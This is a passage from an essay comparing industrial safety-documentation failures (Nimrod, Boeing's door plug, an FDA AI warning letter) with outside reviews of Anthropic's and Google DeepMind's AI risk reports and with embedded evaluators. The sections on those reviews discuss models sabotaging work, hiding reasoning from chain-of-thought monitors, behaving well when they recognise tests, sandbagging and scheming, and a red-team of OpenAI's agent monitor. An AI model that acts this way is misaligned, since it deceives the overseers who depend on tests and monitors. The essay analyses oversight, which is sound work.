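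Human review alone would not have been enough either, because a reviewer who has never heard of process validation will not notice that it is missing, however carefully they read. The FDA seems to have recognised this, since it also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation before asking the agency to close the case.

*FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (NutraIngredients, 2026) reports that this was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. An attorney quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) did not think the agency opposed the technology. That is a fair reading, since the FDA set a condition for using AI in the letter and did not forbid it.

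### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air pipe near one of the tanks. The pipe was part of the original design, and engineers made the danger worse by adding a cooling system and, later, equipment for refuelling in flight.

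The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod a few years earlier, because its rules had begun to require one even for old aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how the safety case came about. The loss is evidence of what can happen when people produce a safety document mainly because a rule requires one. It is not evidence about how organisations answer findings, because no inspector had criticised the Nimrod and asked for a safety case in reply.

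BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did the first two phases of the work. The ministry's project team finished it, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave the impression at the 2004 handover meetings that it had completed the task, without disclosing how much remained.

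Two other organisations could have noticed. The project team gave a relatively junior person the job of managing the safety case and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ supported the work without reading the reports. The project team then dealt with the open hazards itself and classified the fire risk as "tolerable". Anyone who looked only at the process would have seen that a specialist author, an expert customer and an independent adviser had all approved the result.

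Haddon-Cave thought the deeper problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than thirty years. People who believe this have little reason to look hard for hazards, and the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

BAE Systems, which prepared the Nimrod safety case, knew the aircraft's design better than anyone, but the crews and mechanics who used the aircraft every day had too little part in preparing it. "Low-context" may therefore also describe engineers who know the drawings but not the condition of an ageing aircraft.

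Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases in general were too long, written in obscure language, routinely outsourced and aimed at compliance. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" and make them succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning that the people who operate the equipment should own them. Length mattered because the people who signed for the Nimrod's safety case had not read it, and they would have had less excuse for not reading a shorter one. Operators should own the case because they know which parts leak and have to live with the consequences of its conclusions.

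One weakness of his remedy is that operators may be as sure as anyone that a familiar aircraft is safe. A critical outsider still needs to read a safety case written in-house, and QinetiQ was supposed to do that.

After the accident, the RAF stopped using the hot-air system in flight and later stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air. Both changes addressed the fire hazard directly, without waiting for improved documentation. The ministry retired the aircraft in March 2010 and set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, the following month.

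### Boeing and the record nobody made

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 a few minutes after the aircraft left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an emergency exit. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

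Boeing workers had opened the plug in September 2023, at the factory in Renton, Washington, so that contractors could replace damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required a removal record whenever workers took out an installed part. The record would have created a job to refit the bolts and an inspection to check them. Nobody made the record, so no inspector knew to check the plug when workers closed it without its bolts.

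This case is a strong argument against treating documentation as a distraction from the work. When one shift on an assembly line finishes what another began, a record may be its only way to learn what was done. A few minutes of paperwork would probably have prevented the accident. The missing record also hampered the investigators, who had to reconstruct the job from photographs, messages and interviews.

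The door team also lacked knowledge of the work, because its only member with experience of opening plugs was on holiday. The NTSB concluded in its 2025 report that Boeing had not given its workers the training, guidance and supervision they needed to follow the removal procedure consistently.

The NTSB found that Boeing's corrective actions had failed to fix problems with this procedure for at least ten years. It also named the FAA's ineffective audits and enforcement as a contributing cause. Like Intas, Boeing had responded to earlier criticism without removing the cause. But Boeing needed its workers to produce a record that they kept leaving out, and making an already confusing procedure longer would not have helped them.

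#### Auditing the factory and the auditor

After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing Boeing's 737 production and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. In March 2024 it announced that it had found multiple failures to meet quality-control requirements at both companies. The *New York Times* reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits and Spirit seven of 13. Auditors at Spirit had watched mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal, which they would probably not have learned from records.

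Boeing responded in May 2024 with a plan that covered training, simpler work instructions, defects from suppliers and jobs done out of sequence. Some of these measures changed the records. Boeing also put signs on door plugs warning workers not to open them without contacting quality staff. The change that most directly changed the work was at Spirit's factory in Kansas, where Boeing began inspecting fuselages and having defects repaired before shipment. The damaged rivets had arrived in Renton with the fuselage, so if they had been repaired in Kansas, workers would have had no reason to open the plug.

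Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told a Senate committee in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspection. The FAA then put more inspectors in the factories. In October 2024 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*, and made 16 recommendations. Identifying problems and resolving them are separate tasks, and the title says the FAA's processes were ineffective at both. If an agency finds a problem but doesn't make sure the company resolves it, the agency will keep writing the same finding.

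#### Who signs for the aircraft

Boeing employees authorized by the FAA had long issued the airworthiness certificate that every new airliner needs. The FAA took this power back for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and for the 787 in 2022.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee who worked on the FAA's behalf had decided that a 737 MAX did not comply, and that a colleague pressed them to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The employee who was pressed knew the work well, so the problem was a conflict of interest rather than a lack of context. The pressure came from the company that paid them, as it did for Gujarat's pollution auditors.

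The FAA returned some of the power to Boeing later that month. Boeing and the FAA would issue certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787 in alternate weeks, which lets the agency compare its own inspections with Boeing's. If FAA inspectors regularly find more faults in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, the delegated checks are probably too lenient.

After the accident, the FAA had also limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing bought most of Spirit that December, which made it directly responsible for the factory that makes the fuselages. It entered 2026 with partial authority to certify its own aircraft and plans to increase production again. Faster production will test the reforms, because a hurried worker is more likely to skip a removal record.

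### How common such failures are

Cases like these can show that a mechanism exists and how it works. At Intas, two analysts approved a plate that neither had counted properly, and at Boeing, an inspection was not done because a form was missing. A statistical study of recalls or restatements could not have revealed either sequence of events.

These four cases cannot show how often organisations answer findings mainly with records, because people investigate organisations that have failed. Suppose 1,000 plants receive a finding, and 300 answer mainly with records while 700 change the work. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second later have a disaster, investigators will examine 30 plants that answered mainly with records and seven that changed the work. About four-fifths of the disasters will be in the first group, although it contains only three in ten of the plants and 270 of its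 300 plants had no disaster.

Investigators also know the outcome before they start. After an accident they search the files for missing signatures and unread reports, and any large organisation has plenty of both. Some aircraft with poor safety cases fly safely until they are retired, and nobody writes a review of them. To find out how much a bad record raises the risk, researchers would have to compare plants and aircraft that had accidents with similar ones that didn't, without knowing which were which when they examined the records.

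## External reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

AI developers have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use, and a few outsiders have published reviews of those arguments. There are too few reviews to analyze statistically, but each can serve as a case report, as the Intas and Boeing investigations did. The reviews differ from those investigations in that none followed a disaster.

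A reviewer's finding may lead the developer to reword its document, which is documentation work. It may also lead to substantive work, such as gathering new evidence with another test of the model, or changing how the company trains, monitors or releases models. A finding that changes only the wording can still be useful, because people who believe an overstated conclusion may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

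Most of the published reviews come from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. They concern risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### A wrong answer about training

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by planting flaws in code or corrupting their successors' training data. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report, along with an internal review and one by METR, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

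Part of the argument was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The model can write out a chain of thought before answering, which people or monitoring software can read for signs of bad intentions. This safeguard weakens if training penalises the model for writing suspicious thoughts, because it may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

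Anthropic found the mistake in the completed checklist because reviewers who understood why the answer mattered asked for more information. If METR had simply filed the checklist, the mistake would probably have stayed in it. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check whether what they knew contradicted those answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

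The question may also have affected practice. METR had proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning. Anthropic suggested steps toward this for future models, and later described in the documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5 how it had addressed the pressure in three of its models. Anthropic might have done some of this anyway, but its response is the clearest sign in the published reviews that a finding influenced how a company trains its models.

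An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. These counts are a poor measure of improvement because some of the remaining issues were new, and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation. As with the falling rate of Part I.A deficiencies in auditing, we can't tell from the totals whether the work improved or just the text.

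A clearer explanation would settle most of the minor issues that remained, such as METR's complaint that Anthropic had not indicated which evidence its argument depended on most. Two of the three remaining significant issues would need experiments. METR thought that Opus 4 might learn to hide bad aims without ever reasoning about them in writing, and that it might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic could rewrite a paragraph to make its claims about these risks more modest, but that would not reduce the risks.

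### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It focused on AI research, which it understands best, and treated this as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for those tests to rule out that it could automate research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

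METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Eleven of the sixteen people initially chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

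Anthropic contacted those five. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer directly. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) described Anthropic's conclusion as counting a missing response as a negative one.

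METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. These were its findings, sorted here by what it would take to resolve them:

| Finding | Grade | What would resolve it | In the updated review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a respondent who never directly answered | Significant | Wording | No |
| Anthropic left out that the assumed software improvements were "modest" | Minor | Wording | No |
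| Anthropic did not argue that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields | Significant | An argument, ideally with evidence comparing fields | Yes |
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Significant | A new survey question | Yes |
| Staff may judge AI's effect on their work badly | Significant | Other kinds of measurement | Yes |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Significant | A broader argument, with evidence on the pace of research | Yes |
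| Anthropic followed up only answers that implied higher risk | Minor | A different survey procedure | Yes |
| The survey's title and framing may have encouraged low-risk answers | Minor | A new survey with neutral wording | Yes |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | A larger survey | Yes |

The expected rewording removed one significant issue and one minor one. It also gave Anthropic a clean result on its presentation of the evidence, where there had been a significant issue. METR still judged the evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion, because summarizing the survey more honestly did not improve the survey itself.

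A larger sample alone would not help much. If 160 people had answered the same question and all had chosen the lowest option, each might still have thought the chance was 40%. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. Even then, it doubted that staff could judge the question well, because its own experiments on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how much AI affects their work.

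Anthropic held follow-up interviews only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct answers that overstated the risk but not answers that understated it. An audit firm that rechecked only its failed tests would make its results look better in the same way. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

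None of these nine findings directly concerns how Anthropic trains, monitors or releases its models. Even the recommendations that METR labelled "risk reduction" are about better surveys and additional indicators, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time. Carrying out every recommendation would have taught Anthropic more about the risk without yet reducing it, though better evidence may later lead the company to be more careful. This focus on evidence is reasonable for a review of whether an argument holds.

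### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR grades an issue by how much it affects the main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but the conclusion still holds. A critical issue would probably lead METR to disagree with the conclusion.

On this scale, a very weak argument can still receive no critical issues if METR has other grounds for believing the conclusion, as happened with the February report. METR accepted that the risk was very low because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical.

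The PCAOB is stricter with auditors, because a Part I.A deficiency stands even if the company's accounts turn out to be correct. The February report would probably have failed by that standard. METR explained the difference plainly in its summary, but a reader who looked only for critical issues would miss it.

METR had relied partly on the same kind of outside evidence in an earlier verdict. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Its main doubt was whether evaluation awareness had weakened the tests. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment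 had missed, which suggested there might be more.

Months of public use without incident can reassure people about a model that is already on sale. No such record exists when a company is deciding whether to release a model, or when only employees use it. The developer's own evidence matters most in these cases because METR would have the least other evidence to consider.

### The timetable and the veto

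METR began its official review of the February report on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic shared further private evidence. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both finished versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. The review took seven weeks, which is quick compared with a PCAOB inspection, but AI companies replace their models much faster than retailers replace their accounts.

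Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and, because the process was a pilot, could also veto publication. It did neither. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. That would be an improvement, because a reviewer who knows the company can suppress a report may soften it without being asked, and nobody outside would know.

Publishing two versions is a useful safeguard. METR advises readers to use the original review, which still contains the findings Anthropic planned to fix by rewording. Kramer similarly suggested that audit firms' clients compare the PCAOB's draft and final reports. In the 2025 pilot, however, METR published only the later version and gave the earlier number of issues in a footnote, so readers cannot see which problems Anthropic had removed or how.

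### What had changed by August

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contained corrected sentences and listed other changes, including an updated threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy that took effect in July. The company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's contribution plausibly explains the increase.

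A threshold based on the speed of research addresses one of METR's significant concerns, that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it. The August report also included leading indicators of progress, a type of evidence METR had recommended in the spring. Anthropic may have had other reasons for both changes, and neither makes a survey of employees more precise. Still, the new threshold requires the company to measure something, which rewording a survey result does not.

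The history of evaluation awareness is less encouraging. METR raised it as a significant issue in October 2025 and as its main disagreement in March 2026. In August, Anthropic acknowledged, as a limitation of its analysis, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. Acknowledging the problem is better than ignoring it, but it only changes what the analysis says. The problem's return does not prove neglect, since people may not yet know how to solve it. Still, an FDA investigator who found the same problem at three successive visits would want to know what the plant had tried in between.

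Writing a risk report can also reveal faults in a developer's practices. The news article *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) highlights Anthropic's disclosure that filters against biological weapons had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The blogger thezvi, who had at first been sceptical of such reports, concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He also noted that the report was 186 pages long. The people who signed the Nimrod's safety case had not read it, and a long report also risks being signed unread, even when it is candid.

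METR reviewed two sections of the August report, on misalignment and on automated research. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

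#### Just under a factor of two

METR had far more material for the section on automated research, and found that the private and public versions of the report gave different impressions. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

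METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording matters because two is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Many of the false readings in Gujarat were just below the legal level, which is a reason to be careful with results that fall just inside a limit. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because the company gave METR the figures and the doubts about them, whereas Gujarat's auditors hid the truth from the regulator.

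In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date. If so, outsiders learned about it nearly four months late. They also had to take much of the reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

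In the same week, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the companion study, concluded from that study that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Crossing a threshold improves safety only if the company then acts differently. In the February report, Anthropic wrote that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, its risk reports would need to be more comprehensive. A more comprehensive report might require new tests and closer monitoring, or it might mostly require more documentation.

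### A review with little access

The most detailed public review of another company's argument is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), which examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, they worked from what the company had published.

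Google DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form. Let H stand for severe harm by a scheming model, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for situational awareness, meaning that the model understands its own circumstances well enough to exploit them. Then:

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The first line of argument is a theory about how harm happens, and the company supported the second with tests of the model. If the theory is wrong, a model that fails every test of stealth could still be dangerous.

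Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents as evidence against the theory. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Causing either accident took only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks, so a misaligned model with the same access might not need exceptional stealth.

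The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers imply. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm for this safety case, so the reviewers adopted their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion, and Knight lost less than half of that. The CrowdStrike example is enough to support their point, since they put the damage in Britain at $2 billion or more. Google DeepMind's theory depends on the premise that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. A large accident under ordinary oversight counts against that premise, even if Google DeepMind meant to cover only deliberate harm.

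#### How much a failed test shows

Barrett and colleagues also asked how strongly the tests supported the second line. Their method compares how likely a test result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without dangerous stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time and a dangerously stealthy model would fail them 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely from the first model as from the second, so someone who began with even odds should be 95% confident after a failure that the model is safe in this respect. But a stealthy model might also fail because the tests are too narrow, or because it deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. If it would fail half the time for these reasons, the ratio drops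 to 1.9 and the confidence to 66%.

The reviewers did not assign probabilities for the real tests because the figures would have been too subjective. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities these tests measured, and only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in actual use. The two team members who did this part of the work found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but that the resulting assessments were not directly useful. This is a good reason not to make the step compulsory in every review.

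### Why these reviewers mostly wanted documents

Barrett and colleagues label 16 process recommendations in the main part of their paper. In seven, they advise reviewers to obtain a description, model, justification or other record from the developer. The other nine cover what reviewers should analyse themselves, such as possible routes to harm or gaps in the logic, though some of these also rely on the developer having supplied its own analysis for comparison. They do not recommend a new test of the AI model in any of the 16, but they include evaluations that better resemble real use when describing more generally what a review can achieve.

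The reviewers wanted the documents because they could not tell whether the argument covered the model alone or also the tools and memory that employees might give it. "Internal deployment" might mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls products such as Search and Android. They also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. Without this information, a reviewer can't easily choose a relevant test.

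More broadly, Barrett and colleagues criticise the method itself. They argue that tests of behaviour alone cannot justify a high-stakes decision about a model whose inner workings remain opaque, because the tests show what the model did on particular tasks, while the safety claim is about what it is unable to do. They also consider human oversight a weak foundation, since an AI model can produce work faster than people can realistically check it. They point out that product tests are never enough for regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, who also want assurance about the organisation and how it works.

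That last argument deserves some caution because assurance about an organisation usually consists of records, which can fail to reflect how the work is done, as the Nimrod's safety case did. A compliance team, or an AI agent like the one at Purolea, could write a plausible account of how a company oversees its models without knowing whether anyone follows the procedures it describes.

Barrett and colleagues warn that a safety case helps people understand risks only in a culture that does not treat it as a "compliance deliverable". Some of the documents they want would be difficult to write without doing real work. To produce a sound analysis of how its model might cause harm, for example, a developer has to think about which systems the model can reach. A reviewer could then check the analysis against the model's permissions, but without access to the company could check only whether the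 document looks complete.

Access may explain much of the difference between the two sets of reviews. METR had its own test results and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, and it uncovered an error about training by asking questions. Barrett and colleagues worked from a published paper and mostly found omissions and claims that did not follow. Reviewers who see only documents will tend to find faults in documents, as the multitask theory suggests. But the reviews also differ in company, method and subject, so access is only one possible explanation.

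Barrett and colleagues add that if they had been in close contact with Google DeepMind, they might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing analyses before going further. The company would then have had to produce more documents before anyone asked for another test. Whether this improved safety would depend on who wrote the documents and whether writing them revealed a risk the company had overlooked. The paper records no change that Google DeepMind made in response to the review.

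### What a handful of reviews can support

METR has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, two of them in two versions. These and the review of Google DeepMind's safety case show that outside questions can expose a mistake inside a company, and that a developer can remove a significant finding by rewording while the evidence stays inadequate. They cannot show how often either happens, because companies that invite reviewers may be more willing to correct themselves than those that do not, and five reviews of one company provide little evidence about others.

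METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies, assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But METR made its own assessment rather than reviewing a developer's argument, so the report cannot show how the other three companies respond when a reviewer faults their reasoning.

The reviews also don't show how a developer responds when a criticism would require it to change its plans. In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk it had examined was low. Anthropic could accept METR's criticism without having to withdraw a model or stop using it. Audit firms and drug plants are most tempted to amend their records when the alternative is to withdraw an opinion or stop a production line. Nobody has yet published a case in which METR graded an issue in a risk report as critical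 and the company had to choose between changing its plans and changing the report's text.

There is little sign so far that staff who understand the models poorly are writing these documents. Anthropic's pilot report lists the company's own researchers and managers as its authors, and METR could question employees directly. That could change as laws and company policies require more reports on fixed dates. Outsiders would struggle to notice the change because the published reviews don't record who drafted each reply.

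Reviewers could make future cases more informative with little extra work. For each finding, METR could record whether Anthropic responded with new text, a new test or a change in training or monitoring, and who prepared the response. At the next review, METR could check whether the change had lasted. For example, if Anthropic surveys a larger group and asks for more precise answers, METR could compare the responses with its own measurements of the same model. The survey would be more credible if the two matched closely, but a poor match would be a reason to stop relying on it, however well Anthropic described the results.

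## Inspecting AI laboratories from inside

Outsiders who find a weak argument in an AI developer's risk report usually have to ask the developer for the evidence behind it. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, and can look in the company's data or ask the researcher who ran the test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer admit such evaluators, and promised that Anthropic would. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, although Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose whether to admit its evaluators.

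### The terms at Anthropic

By October, six METR employees had equipment and workspace at Anthropic and could use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them. These terms are better for METR than those of earlier reviews, which let Anthropic block publication altogether, but Anthropic still controls the evidence.

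Anthropic set out its reasons for working with independent evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to be publicly accountable but says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some details would help malicious users and others are commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see those details and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

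Anthropic's agreement with the consultancy Accenture came a month earlier. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend). According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic conceded that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

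Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer pooled or government money, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. A customer of that size also has some leverage, however. METR, by contrast, is funded by donations. It accepts free use of developers' models but no money from them, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

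Anthropic and other developers have also pledged, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Some companies had already let outsiders in for specific jobs. METR's *Updates* describe how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A three-week exercise can answer a specific question well, but the visitors leave before they can see whether the company acts on the answer.

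### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows what outsiders can do with much deeper access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly six person-months, compared with four for the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case, so METR's main advantage was access rather than time.

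METR had Anthropic's own data but could only roughly estimate how fast the company's models were improving. It concluded that improvement on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times the old rate. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

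The data did help METR judge how much weight to give the staff's impressions. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher may write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training run, so the polls are a poor measure of how quickly the models improve. Anthropic's February risk report had relied mainly on a staff survey for a related claim, and METR could do little at the time except criticise the questions.

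METR worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. The evaluators were like PCAOB inspectors who had moved into the audit firm's office. They had far more files and could question anyone about them, but they still relied on the company's own measurements.

Readers of the assessment have much less evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the terms announced in October gave it, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned readers that they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

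A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The danger is real, since instructions for speeding up AI research could worsen the problem METR was studying. But Anthropic, the company being assessed, also decided how much an elected committee could learn about the assessment.

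Some critics doubted from the start that METR could do this job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it lacked the independence and the staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

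METR's assessment, published seven weeks later, supports only part of this criticism. METR reached a less reassuring conclusion than the one Anthropic had given the public in August, and said the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold by July. Friendly evaluators could easily have left that out. The redactions, however, support Gyges's point about authority, because METR could object to them but not overrule them.

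### What governments can demand

American states have begun by requiring developers to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, a small sum for a company of that size.

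A published framework is a written procedure, and an AI company can depart from it in practice as easily as a drug plant can depart from its own. Incident reports are more useful for studying inspection because they could eventually provide a record of outcomes. But as with reports from airline crews, their number can rise simply because people report a larger share of incidents.

Illinois goes further. Its law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits' effect on safety will depend heavily on whether the auditors test models and safeguards or mainly check that the company has the documents its framework mentions.

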